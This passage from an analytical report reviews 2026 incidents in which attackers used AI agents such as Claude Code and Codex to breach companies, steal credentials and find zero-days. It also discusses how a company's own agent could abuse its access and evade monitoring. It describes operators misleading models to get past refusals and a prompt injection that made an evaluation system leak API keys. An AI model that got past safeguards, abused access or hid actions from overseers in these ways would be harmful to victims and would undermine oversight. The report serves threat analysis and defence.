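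Anthropic's September 2026 report does include such traces, but it gives no overall figures on the scale of misuse, as Martin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*.

Beaumont's other complaint was that the techniques were all off the shelf and that defenders could already detect them. A researcher at the security firm Huntress who uses the name Russian Panda found it interesting that attackers were using MCP "to automate the boring stuff", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. At the congressional hearing, Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who once led security work at Mozilla, accepted that the methods may not have been new but considered the way AI coordinated them a critical development. Familiar methods still work when a victim has not fixed a known weakness, so an agent can use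 free tools without having to invent new techniques.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wrote that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had sped up and which standard tools could have done, how often people had to intervene, or how reliable the output was. A conventional scanner can list hundreds of services without a language model, so if the 80 to 90% includes a lot of scanning, part of it measures automation that attackers already had. Anthropic's examples of agents writing code for a particular flaw and sorting stolen data are more persuasive, but two examples cannot establish a percentage. Klein himself told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

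The low number of successes is also hard to interpret. Four of about 30 targets were breached, or about 13%, but there is no published success rate for a human team against the same organisations. Some attempts may have failed because the agents made mistakes, and others because the target had no weakness they could reach. Anthropic was banning the group's accounts during its ten-day investigation, which may have cut some attempts short.

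Other critics doubted the attribution. The Grugq, a well-known security researcher, asked why Chinese hackers would need an American model if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought a state group would more likely use a private model, and suggested that this one wanted publicity. Graham answered that the group used Claude because American models were the best available. He made that argument while urging Congress to keep restricting chip exports to China, a policy Anthropic supports. The dispute matters for deciding who was responsible, but much less for judging what the agents could do.

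Later publications have mostly repeated the percentage rather than tested it. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, gives both the 80 to 90% and the four to six decision points as background. VentureBeat rounded the figure up to 90%. MITRE's catalogue entry cites a single reference for every technique it lists. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1263* gathers 34 reports of the campaign but describes it with words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly". One of those reports still gives the uncorrected figure of thousands of requests per second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributed the percentage to "one AI developer" and stated that nobody had yet reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from end to end. Events later in 2026 made that statement out of date.

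In June 2026, Guru and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that GTG-1002 had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and that the agent had decided in real time what to do and which data to collect. Their account adds detail about the victims, but like the earlier one it comes from Anthropic, and they do not explain how the percentage was calculated.

Independent tests support the more limited conclusion that agents could do this kind of work. Coates cited a Stanford test on a live network in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional penetration testers. About 82% of the weaknesses it reported were valid. The rest were false findings, a problem that also appeared in GTG-1002. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), a paper on agents that imitate known hacking groups, describes tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues on undefended practice networks. An AI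 attacker took over a company-style network in about four hours and a harder, military-style one in about 48. Anthropic also documented the same methods spreading to other attackers in 2026, which is further evidence that GTG-1002 was not a fluke.

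## How much skill the human operator had to supply

GTG-1002's operators could build a framework for running several agents at once, so their expertise may explain some of what the agents achieved. A novice's success is better evidence of what an agent can do. If someone who could not carry out an intrusion alone breaches a company by giving vague instructions, most of the know-how must have come from the agent and its tools. In the summer of 2026, two groups of researchers published studies of logs that attackers had left exposed, and the two groups seem to disagree about how much the operator's skill matters.

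### A novice who breached 14 companies

The clearest case of a novice succeeding is in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, which the security research group OALABS published in June 2026. An attacker had broken into a server belonging to a friend of the group and was running Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on it to attack other organisations. The owner copied the attacker's working folder before cleaning the machine. The folder contained full logs of more than 1,000 agent sessions, including the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' written reasoning. It also contained evidence of breaches at 14 or more companies.

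The attacker did nearly all of the hacking through Claude, often with prompts as short as "recon this", an instruction to survey a target. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* quotes the researchers as writing that Claude filled in what many of these prompts left out. It researched the services a target had exposed to the internet, identified possible weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, checked that it had access and collected data. In one prompt, quoted in flyingpenguin's opinionated blog post *Mythos Buster*, the attacker asked whether there was any chance of getting a shell, meaning command-line control of the target. An experienced intruder would normally judge that from the survey results.

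Claude also wrote a report on each successful breach, estimating what the stolen data was worth, and ranked the companies by value in a file titled "Goldmine". The attacker still supplied the goal and started each piece of work. He also had a routine for getting free access to agents. He stole his copy of Claude Code from a software developer's compromised server and kept other stolen copies in archives.

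He was careless about hiding his identity. He asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which gave his full name, location and education, and later confirmed his home IP address to the agent. OALABS believes he is a young man in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. But such carelessness is weak evidence of low skill. Anthropic reports that the French-speaking criminal who exposed a staging server and several Telegram tokens also ran ten cloud machines that searched 1.8 million Android apps for credentials.

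The researchers found nothing in the logs to confirm that the Addis Ababa attacker made any money. He may have sold data outside the recorded sessions. The models' safeguards may have slowed him down, because most of the ten policy blocks in the logs came when he asked how to profit from the data. But he eventually got a list of options, including extortion and selling access, so if he made no money, a lack of ideas was probably not the reason.

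The Addis Ababa attacker used general-purpose coding agents, and the models themselves wrote many of the attack tools that OALABS found. This is some evidence against the argument in *Mythos Buster* that the success of such attacks depends on the scaffolding and that the models are interchangeable. In Anthropic's tests on simulated company networks, earlier Claude models had needed a custom attack toolkit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on a minority of the networks without one. Anthropic also simulated the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax, and Sonnet 4.5 stole all of the simulated personal data using only standard tools. It immediately recognised a publicly known flaw and wrote code to exploit it without looking anything up.

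OALABS notes that the attacker's models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, were at least one generation behind the best available. A novice using a newer model might therefore need to contribute even less, unless the model's safeguards stopped him.

### What experience added in the Talos logs

*Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), by the networking company Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, examines a larger set of attackers through prompt logs and other files they had exposed by mistake. It concludes that an attacker's existing skill "largely determines" how much they achieve with AI. Novices could produce malicious tools that technically worked, but had trouble improving or updating them. Skilled attackers built effective platforms for breaking into networks, as well as systems for finding zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs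 reveal evolving tactics* (2026) summarised the difference, reporting that novices struggled to get beyond making the tools for an attack. In both studies, operators often misrepresented the work as authorised.

One of the novices Talos described wanted a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines. The person knew what the tool should do, but their questions showed little understanding of how it worked. The model built a basic version, and the person seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs that could send the traffic. The model objected more and more as the real purpose became obvious, so the person had to argue with it over each repair. Talos says only that the person could have earned money from attacks.

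The operators of Hephaestus were at the other extreme. Their framework ran each intrusion without human action once it had started. They divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents and wrote 15 playbooks, each covering one stage. Talos found evidence of a series of successful compromises, mainly in Southeast Asia. The playbooks look like human expertise written down for agents, but some of the expertise in a playbook may come from a model. Talos expects such frameworks to spread because people can have AI write them and then improve them by analysing their logs.

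The novice and the Hephaestus operators had different goals, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of skill. Two people hunting for software flaws make a fairer comparison, because both apparently wanted bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws. One gave the model a detailed file listing the systems it could test, the steps to follow and the reward for each class of flaw. That person, who appeared to be a legitimate researcher, got more than 40 documented findings. The other asked for critical bugs of every kind at once, told the model to "be creative" and became frustrated with the results.

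Even this comparison doesn't isolate skill, because the model worked with the first person without objection but often asked the second for proof of permission. Some of the second person's poor results may therefore reflect the model's refusals rather than a lack of direction.

Most of Talos's cases fall between the extremes:

| Operator | Talos's assessment of skill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese speaker testing Brazilian websites | Junior to intermediate in security, less experienced as a developer | The agent ran more than 500 commands, but about 1.9 million password guesses in one attack produced no login |
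| French speaker harvesting credentials | Intermediate operator, novice-to-intermediate developer | Data from 54 systems, from a list of 9,180 |
| Turkish speaker mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines | Intermediate operator, novice-to-intermediate developer | Up to 582 machines mining at once, with payments to the operator's wallet |

Talos sensibly separates skill at running an operation from skill at programming, and does the same for an experienced bulk mailer who left the coding to AI. In standing instructions, the French speaker told the agents to research each service in parallel before writing any code and to record the credentials that failed, which are the habits of someone who knows how to organise the work. The mining case is weaker evidence about AI, because the recovered conversations do not directly connect AI with the mining tools.

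Talos also describes an operator who contributed little and still got results. The operator, a Chinese speaker, usually gave the agent only a goal, a credential or an occasional hint, and the agent took more than 4,200 actions over two long sessions. It found a way to watch recordings from a live-camera service without an account. Its later attempt to take over a server failed.

Talos's conclusion is partly circular because it judged most operators' skill from the same files that recorded their results. For example, it cited faulty and duplicated code as evidence of the French speaker's limited ability, although AI had helped to produce that code. Treating poor output as evidence of low skill makes it appear that low skill caused the poor output. This objection applies less to the denial-of-service case, where the person's own questions showed a lack of understanding.

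### Anthropic's weak correlation

Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts seems to point the other way. Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the risk score and measured how closely it tracked what remained. The correlation was r = 0.28, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for:

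0.28² ≈ 0.08, or about 8%

They concluded that the attackers who gained most from AI were not necessarily the most skilled. They also saw more low- and mid-skill attackers using Claude for live operations in the second half of the year. Earlier, such users had mostly asked for help with preparation.

This result contradicts Talos less directly than it seems to. A novice who hands every task to the model could score highly without breaching anyone, so skill could greatly affect whether attacks succeed while having only a small effect on the score.

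Errors in measuring skill would also lower the correlation. Claude, which graded the users, could easily have taken a terse expert for a novice. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability, which is the share of its variation that reflects real differences. Suppose, for illustration, that only half the variation in Claude's grades reflected real differences in skill:

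0.28 / √0.5 ≈ 0.40

Skill would then account for about 16% of the variation in the rest of the score, which is twice as much but still modest.

As a second check, Guru and colleagues left skill out of the score, and the ranking of the accounts hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.96. This check is less persuasive because skill was only part of one of the score's three components, so removing it was unlikely to reorder the accounts much.

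In September 2026 Anthropic went further and stated that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicated who was behind it. It had seen a lone hacktivist, various criminals and a state espionage operator each sustain campaigns against many victims. A year earlier, it said, such campaigns would have required many skilled people. If a novice's agent can do work that looks expert, investigators can no longer infer from such work that a government is responsible. Experts with agents may still do better than novices with agents.

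Not all the individuals in Anthropic's cases were beginners, either. One Chinese-speaking espionage group, GTG-10007, included two undergraduates at a school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive operations job at another. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common system for running websites. The attack worked on at least four sites. Anthropic presents this as AI turning a low-level activist into a serious threat, but does not establish what the hacktivist could have done without AI.

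### Weak targets and defended ones

Differences in how well victims protected their systems may explain much of the apparent disagreement. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a Russian-speaking attacker who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attacker found firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet and logged in with weak or reused passwords. AWS did not see the attacker exploit any flaws in the firewalls themselves, and it rated the attacker's own ability as low to medium.

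From there the attacker reached several organisations' internal networks and in some cases copied complete databases of login credentials. This was serious damage for a person of modest ability, but the attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated methods. The attacker noted that some targets had installed fixes or closed the connections needed for the attack, and described one victim's key systems as "well-protected". When a network proved difficult, the attacker usually moved on to an easier one.

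The Addis Ababa attacker's agents wrote exploits and ran them, whereas the FortiGate attacker, according to AWS, could not compile custom exploits, find out why an attempt had failed or change approach creatively. This may be because the two used AI differently. AWS reports that the FortiGate attacker mainly used models to write plans and tools, and at one point gave a model the full layout of a victim's network and asked for step-by-step instructions. A person following such a plan has to notice when the network does not match it and adjust. An agent that receives the result of each command can do this itself, so it can replace more of the operator's skill than a written plan can.

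However, the 14 breaches do not show that a novice's agent can defeat good defences. Part of the OALABS report covers exploits for n-days, which are publicly known flaws, and these exploits work only where the owner has not installed a fix. An attacker who doesn't mind which company they breach can try many and get into the vulnerable ones. A spy who needs to get into one particular ministry can't do that, so they will need a more capable agent, more skill of their own, or both.

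### From access to profit

Breaking into a system is also only part of a crime. The French speaker in the Talos logs exploited React2Shell, a critical flaw in widely used web software, and so did the operator in The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026). The second operator used Claude Code and OpenClaw, an agent framework, to support an operation that scanned millions of targets and indiscriminately exploited more than 900. The operator then sorted through the access this gained, checked that the stolen data was genuine and decided where to concentrate. One person with that many compromised systems has to be good at picking the few worth more work.

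Experience seems to help in ways that have little to do with programming. Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, often did not understand the systems they had entered, so they gave an agent a general goal and left the specifics to it. But they knew what to look for, usually customer databases, and they had ways to make money from what they found. The French-speaking criminal with the ten cloud machines already ran an online shop for stolen payment-card records. The Addis Ababa attacker had Claude's estimates of what his data was worth, but the published findings show no sign of a buyer.

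The Turkish speaker in the Talos logs got into file-sharing programs through blank, default or weak passwords and had the machines mine cryptocurrency, which paid straight into a wallet and so needed no buyer. Breaking in took almost no effort, but the operator then had to write one script after another to reconnect lost machines and restart the mining software. An attempt to make the software restart automatically worked on relatively few machines.

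OALABS and Talos can therefore both be right. An agent can supply most of the technical skill needed to breach a weakly defended company, while the operator's experience still affects whether they can get through good defences, keep tools working for months or sell what they steal. The evidence for the first claim is fairly strong, because OALABS could read the prompts alongside the agents' actions. The second claim is plausible but rests on a few cases in which the operators differed in targets, goals and models as well as skill.

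### The comparison that would settle it

A controlled test would give novices and experienced intruders the same agent, practice networks and amount of time. Some networks would have weak passwords and missing security updates, and others would be well defended. The agent would have to treat both groups' requests as equally legitimate, so that testers did not mistake its refusals for an operator's lack of skill. Testers would record separately whether each person got in, kept access after the defenders responded, and identified the data worth taking.

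The operator's contribution at each stage would be the difference between the two groups:

operator's contribution = experts' success rate with the agent − novices' success rate with the agent

Suppose experts broke into 65% of the weak networks and novices 60%, while experts broke into 40% of the defended networks and novices 5%. With these invented numbers, the operator's skill would add 5 percentage points on weak networks and 35 on defended ones. If the gap were also large on weak networks, that would be evidence against the idea that the agent supplied most of the know-how in the OALABS case. If the gap were very small on both, Talos would have overestimated the importance of skill.

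A third group would be even more informative about restraint. Its agents would receive only a target and a goal, with nobody to answer their questions or send them back to work. Even a novice can tell an agent to try again, but a company's own agent would have no such help if it misused its access. Anthropic's Equifax simulation resembles this condition. The agent could complete a theft without an attacker's guidance, but it did so on only a minority of the simulated networks, and the testers had still given it the goal.

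## What agents did with stolen credentials inside victims' systems

An intrusion most resembles a deployed agent's situation after the attacker has logged in with a stolen credential, because the intruder's agent and a company's own agent then both hold credentials the system accepts. The intruder's agent must work out what its credential gives access to and how to get further into the system. A company's agent would need the same abilities to abuse its access.

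Attackers also often get in with stolen credentials. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) found that compromised identities underlay 83% of compromises, and that attackers were using tokens for third-party software services to quietly copy large amounts of data. A service issues a token after a login so that a person or program does not have to send a password with every request. Whoever holds the token can generally use it until it expires or the service cancels it.

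### From one credential to many

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, whom Anthropic groups under the label GTG-50014, each used their own tools but followed the same routine. They tested each credential before using or selling it. When one worked, they searched the victim's systems for stored passwords and keys, copied databases, and looked for the keys the company used to sign its own tokens. If the victim supplied software to other companies, they used its connections to reach those customers too.

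The French-speaking criminal who searched 1.8 million Android apps was one of these affiliates. That search and a parallel operation that collected access tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub supplied the credentials for most of the breaches Anthropic confirmed and linked to this person.

How far an intruder gets depends on how many new credentials each one leads to. Suppose that each working credential leads on average to r others, and that each find is independent of the rest. If r is less than 1, the search eventually dies out, and the expected total, including the original credential, is:

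1 / (1 − r)

That gives 2 credentials if r is 0.5 and 5 if r is 0.8. If r is greater than 1, the search can keep growing until it runs out of systems to enter. Real networks are less regular, but the model separates two reasons an agent might fail. It may be bad at finding and using credentials, or the company may have stored them so carefully that there is little to find. An agent that fails for the second reason could succeed once an employee leaves an administrator's password in a shared file, even if its underlying AI model stays the same.

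### The ShinyHunters affiliates

In one case, an affiliate started with a single stolen developer token and gained full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. An administrator can typically create accounts, change permissions and read or delete almost anything stored there. The affiliate then repeatedly searched the company's internal data stores. The same affiliate also broke into an enterprise software company and began copying its data in bulk within hours.

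Three hours is fast, but how hard the job was depends on what the developer token allowed at first, which Anthropic does not report. An attacker whose token could already change the company's deployment system might need only a few more steps to gain full control. Anthropic also does not report how much of the work the agents did. The case is good evidence that an attacker using agents can turn a developer's access into an administrator's in three hours, but weaker evidence that an agent could do so alone or from a credential with few permissions.

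Anthropic describes a separate operation in which another affiliate broke into a software-as-a-service (SaaS) provider, which runs software for other companies over the internet, and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied a store of login sessions, with over 2,100 sets of tokens for Azure AD, Microsoft's login service, from more than 40 corporate tenants (organisations' separate areas in a shared cloud service). This took about 34 hours, and according to Anthropic, "AI agents performed nearly all of the work."

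The operation may have taken less work than its totals suggest. Collecting 2,100 token sets in 34 hours averages about one a minute, but a single copy of a database can contain thousands of tokens. Taking data from 200 customers also did not require 200 break-ins, because one foothold at the provider gave access to all of it. Anthropic does not say whether the affiliate went on to use the tokens inside the 40 tenants. The more useful finding is that GTG-50014 was, according to Anthropic, among the operations in which agents worked against several victims in parallel for hours or days with minimal human input.

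The affiliates' largest theft by number of victims apparently involved less autonomy, with Claude's role closer to skilled technical assistance than to running the operation. An attacker got into a different SaaS vendor through a flaw in its web pages, gained higher privileges and took data from thousands of customer organisations. Claude helped the attacker understand the vendor's developer and login interfaces, create and convert privileged tokens, and build tools for exporting data across many customers. Anthropic cautions that a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises in its report, so the number of victims is a poor guide to how independently the agents worked.

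According to Anthropic's investigation, the thieves took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identifiers, and posted stolen material on a public website to press for a ransom. Anthropic is the only source for this case. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats the main figures without adding confirmation from a victim or another investigator.

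The affiliates stole AI API keys from several victims and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, which they compromised. The victim whose key they used paid for the agents, and the activity appeared to come from that victim.

### A third of the hacktivist's targets

GTG-50029, the lone French-speaking hacktivist who ran on stolen API keys, is a rare case with a denominator. In the spring of 2026 this person went after European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the software providers they used. Out of 42 tracked targets, the hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14:

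14 / 42 = 33%

With this access, the hacktivist took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of database copies, including records of party donors and members, along with a mailbox of 15,000 messages and student applications, some from minors. At one victim, the hacktivist planted software that recorded the passwords people typed and tampered with the backups, so that restoring them would bring the infection back. At a media outlet, they added a script to the website that profiled thousands of visitors' browsers, and used it to hunt for the editorial staff's logins.

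The hacktivist's success rate of one in three is far higher than the rates in other cases. The GTG-1002 spies breached about 13% of their targets, and the French speaker in the Talos logs got data from 54 systems on a list of 9,180, or 0.6%. The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of more than 50, and much of that gap probably comes from how each target list was drawn up. A list compiled after scanning for weak sites will produce a higher success rate than a list of every site that runs a certain program. Anthropic does not explain how organisations came to be counted among the 42, or whether the hacktivist seriously attacked all of them.

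The small number of targets adds uncertainty too. Even if the 42 were a random sample of similar organisations and each result were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 21% to 48%. The results were almost certainly not independent, because the same WordPress flaw let the hacktivist into at least four sites. If those sites belonged to four of the 14 organisations, fixing the flaw might have lowered the rate to 24% (10 of 42).

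For judging a company's own agent, the larger problem is that the 33% measures how often the hacktivist got in. The probability that an attack ends in theft has two parts:

P(theft) = P(getting in) × P(theft once inside)

Suppose the hacktivist stole data from seven of the 14 organisations. The overall theft rate would then be 7 / 42, or about 17%, but the rate after entry would be 50%. A company's own agent is already inside its systems, so only the 50% would be relevant to it. Anthropic has not published the real figure, or a rate after entry for the ShinyHunters affiliates. Estimating theirs would require counting every working credential an agent received, including those that gained it nothing.

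### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

Google Threat Intelligence Group published another case on 8 September 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reported that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had traced a campaign to an attacker who seemed to be after money. The attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then set up a group of agents there using an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and prepared instruction files. The agents scanned other organisations' systems for weaknesses and collected thousands of credentials.

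The campaign, including planning and building the system, took less than six hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* counts the time from after the attacker had compromised the cloud environment, so the six hours exclude the initial break-in. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the agents managed the scanning, fixed problems as they arose and switched between network addresses without manual intervention.

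The agents in this case mostly used one victim's computers as a base for stealing other organisations' credentials. The coverage describes no movement deeper into the victim's own network, so the case provides less evidence than the ShinyHunters intrusions about what an agent can do with a key to its owner's database. It is more relevant to an agent that can start programs on its owner's cloud account, because it could use that computing power to attack outsiders.

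"Thousands" is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the credentials worked or what they gave access to. Checking them may not take much human labour, though. CyberInsider reported that Google found a separate exposed server running Recon, a system that could organise and validate more than 23,800 stolen secrets.

SiliconANGLE reported that Google had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets, while CyberInsider reported more narrowly that Google had not seen anyone automate the whole path from discovering a zero-day to exploiting it. The narrower version fits the six-hour theft better, since Google considered that campaign important for its speed and independence, not for any new technique. By 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) was advising defenders on highly automated intrusions that attackers had run with ready-made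 agent frameworks.

### What the agents decided and what people told them

People and agents contributed different things in the three sets of cases:

| Operation | What people supplied | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| ShinyHunters affiliates | A general goal, such as using a credential against a certain organisation | Studied the environment, wrote and ran scripts, summarised the results and tried again until they finished |
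| Lone hacktivist | The political targets and a framework for managing agents, developed with AI | Surveyed systems before and after login, reviewed code and checked findings |
| Six-hour theft | Access to a cloud environment, a prompt and prepared instructions | Ran the scans, fixed errors and changed network addresses |

The affiliates' way of working, which Anthropic calls "vibe hacking", relied most on the agent. Companies set up their systems differently, which used to slow intruders down, but Anthropic now considers obscurity a poor defence because AI can quickly make sense of unusual configurations. It offers no measurements to support this. However, an operator who doesn't understand the victim's network can't tell the agent which server to try next, so when such an operator succeeds, the agent or its tools must have supplied much of that knowledge.

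The six-hour theft is less clear on this point because prepared instructions can range from a loose description of the job to a list of every step. An agent following a detailed list still has to recognise and repair errors, as the agents in this case did, but it makes fewer choices about where to go. Success with detailed instructions is therefore weaker evidence of what an agent can do with only a credential and an ordinary task.

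People still set the goals, and Anthropic found that they remained heavily involved in turning stolen data into money. In the Russian espionage operation GTG-20006, a person made each targeting decision while Claude ran commands in the victims' networks. It is less clear whether people or agents decided what was valuable. The affiliates usually went straight for customer databases, but an agent could probably guess that these are worth stealing without guidance from an experienced criminal. An agent made similar judgements when it ranked stolen data in the Addis Ababa attacker's "Goldmine" file.

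The evidence that an agent can make sense of an unfamiliar network and choose its next step applies reasonably well to a company's own agent. A person supplied the criminal purpose in every one of these cases, so they are not evidence that a company's agent would develop one itself.

### How a company's own agent differs from an intruder's

Intruders had little need to hide their activity. Dekel and Fakterman found that attackers' agents left distinct operational traces, and the French-speaking affiliate uploaded material to a public text-sharing site from inside a victim's environment. An affiliate whose stolen token stops working can move on to another token or another company. Stealth also matters less to an extortionist, who has to tell the victim about the theft to collect a ransom. By contrast, a company's own agent has one owner, who can switch it off after a single suspicious action.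 An agent that needed to conceal its actions would therefore face a harder task than the affiliates' agents did.

An intruder's agent is also harder to monitor than a company's own. A victim sees the intruder's logins and database queries but not the prompts, because the agent runs on someone else's account. A company can record every tool call its own agent makes, and often its written reasoning. These records give the company an advantage if a person or program reads them in time. A daily review of the logs would have come too late to stop the three-hour takeover. John Hultquist, Google Threat Intelligence Group's chief analyst, expects criminals to favour attacks that are "faster than we can respond to", according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

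In other ways a company's agent would be harder to spot. Security software often looks for logins from strange places or at strange times, but a deployed agent logs in from the expected address with its own credential. Similarly, the traffic in the six-hour theft looked legitimate to the organisations it reached because it came from the victim's own addresses.

Tools and permissions probably matter most. The affiliates' agents could write scripts, run them and use whatever they found. A billing agent that can only look up an account and issue a refund cannot do this, however capable its model is. A coding agent with a command line and a developer's token is much closer to the three-hour case. A company could bring its agent's access closer to what the agent needs by giving it a short-lived credential for one system. This would help whether the agent refuses to abuse its access or merely fails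 to recognize that it could.

Intruders could also give up on difficult victims, whereas a company's agent has only the company's systems to work with. Those systems may be better defended than those of the 14 organisations the hacktivist entered.

On the other hand, a deployed agent may already have information that an intruder has to search for. Gen Digital, a security company, examined what thieves can take from coding agents installed on developers' computers. Depending on the setup, the agents' files may contain tokens and other credentials, past conversations, and traces of the developer's projects. A thief could use these files to get into an account and work out what is valuable in it. The agent that uses the files may have the same information during its normal work, so it could skip some of the searching that took up the affiliates' time.

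An outsider can sometimes direct a system that already has access to a victim's credentials, without stealing a login. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic labels GTG-50020 planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation system. The system then disclosed the credentials the vendor had issued it for legitimate work, including production keys for several AI providers. The criminal used the keys to continue the attack and tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days.

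## Vulnerability research and operations that ran unattended

In 2026, investigators also reported agents that searched for zero-days and operations that ran for hours or days with little or no supervision. Both demand more of an agent than using a stolen credential or working under an operator who can prompt it to continue when it stalls. To find a zero-day, an agent must notice a mistake that the software's makers missed, and during a long unattended run, small errors have time to build up.

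### The flaws GTG-10007 found

GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. It also ran an ongoing programme to find flaws in security software and network appliances. Anthropic describes the programme as an automated "exploit foundry".

The agents loaded a product's software into a decompiler, a program that turns machine code into something closer to what a programmer wrote. They read the result, sometimes making thousands of requests to the decompiler, and used notes from earlier research to suggest where the product might be vulnerable. Then they wrote code to exploit each suspected flaw, tested it on a copy of the product in the group's own lab, and revised it until it worked.

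Testing exploits on a laboratory copy made the agents' findings more reliable, because it showed whether the exploits worked. An agent can easily report a flaw that does not exist, much as GTG-1002's agents reported credentials that did not work.

One workflow, which ran continuously on network appliances, produced more than a dozen of what Anthropic calls "possible" zero-days in a month. Anthropic does not say how many of them passed the laboratory test. The flaws it describes as validated were in a major security product, and it says only that there were "multiple". The programme also produced working exploits for several families of appliances, but some of these may have used flaws that were already public.

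Anthropic could see the agents' tool calls, so there is good evidence that agents did much of the searching. The evidence is weaker that the flaws were new or that the exploits would work on customers' real devices, because Anthropic does not name the products or report that their makers confirmed anything. The group tried to break into the same appliances at several government organisations, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the group used these flaws or whether the attempts succeeded.

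### The zero-day Google attributes to AI

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A group of criminals planned to use it on many victims at once. The exploit let someone with a valid password skip the second login check in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems. Google worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw, and thinks that finding the exploit may have prevented the attack.

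Google does not believe the criminals used its own model, Gemini, so it presumably had no records of how they used AI. Its "high confidence" that AI helped to find and exploit the flaw comes from the exploit script, which had a textbook layout, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model for the code.

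The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another:

likelihood ratio = P(such a script | AI found the flaw) / P(such a script | a person found it and AI wrote the script)

A model wrote the script under both explanations, so the script's style should be about equally probable under each. The ratio of the two probabilities is then close to 1, and the style barely changes the odds.

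Google's better argument is based on the type of flaw: the tool's developer had written an exception that contradicted the login check. Conventional scanners mostly look for crashes and badly handled input, so they tend to miss such contradictions, while a model can compare what code is meant to do with what it does. This makes discovery by AI more plausible, although people also find such errors by reading code. Google uses an agent called Big Sleep to find software flaws, so the doubt is more about what happened in this case than about whether agents can find such flaws.

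Google could examine the flaw itself but had to infer what AI contributed. Anthropic reports no outside confirmation of what the agents found, though it could watch them work. The lone hacktivist's WordPress exploit has the best evidence of working in practice, because it got into victims' sites, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the hacktivist or Claude first noticed the flaw.

### Espionage that continued while people were away

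GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group that tampered with hotel Wi-Fi, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It was particularly interested in military drones. According to Anthropic, its activity matches public reporting on the hacking group Midnight Blizzard.

The group automated much of the routine work of spying. Its agents registered web addresses for phishing, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. When security products detected the group's malware, agents modified it and prepared it for reuse. Agents also extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group's thefts included more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority and the complete development kit for a drone's vision system.

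People stepped in mainly to refine a workflow by editing its "skills", the instruction files that drove it. They directed the break-ins more closely, so the phishing, tool maintenance and sorting were closer to unattended. Sorting is also a fairly safe job to leave to an agent, because a misfiled document does the spies little harm, while a clumsy command inside a ministry's network could expose them.

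GTG-10007 kept its operation going with a saved campaign memory that recorded targets, credentials and how far each attack had got. A lead agent divided the work among many other agents running in parallel. During reconnaissance, each round's findings went into the memory and added targets for the next.

The group also had 13 agents that collected material on a schedule, much of it from public US military and government websites. Other software summarised and scored what they found, then delivered it to a portal as intelligence-style reports. Even if this system ran for months, that would not show that any one agent can work for long, because an agent that fails in one run can start afresh in the next. Anthropic does not report how long any single run lasted.

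### The Cairn campaign

Better figures on time and cost come from attackers who left their control panels open to the internet. In *Inside Cairn*, Snorre Fagerland (2026) of the security company NorForge found more than 20 such panels that were probably malicious. Cairn is an open-source platform that coordinates agents on a problem, and its author says it was not designed for hacking.

Each Cairn project has a starting point and a goal. When an agent discovers something, it posts a "fact" on a blackboard that all the project's agents can read, and it records what it will do next as an "intent". The agents repeat this cycle until they reach the goal or run out of promising routes. A person can also post hints on the blackboard.

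Fourteen of the panels appeared to belong to one Chinese-language operation with more than 1,100 attack projects. Its operators seemed to want lasting access to online shops and their payment systems so they could make money from it later.

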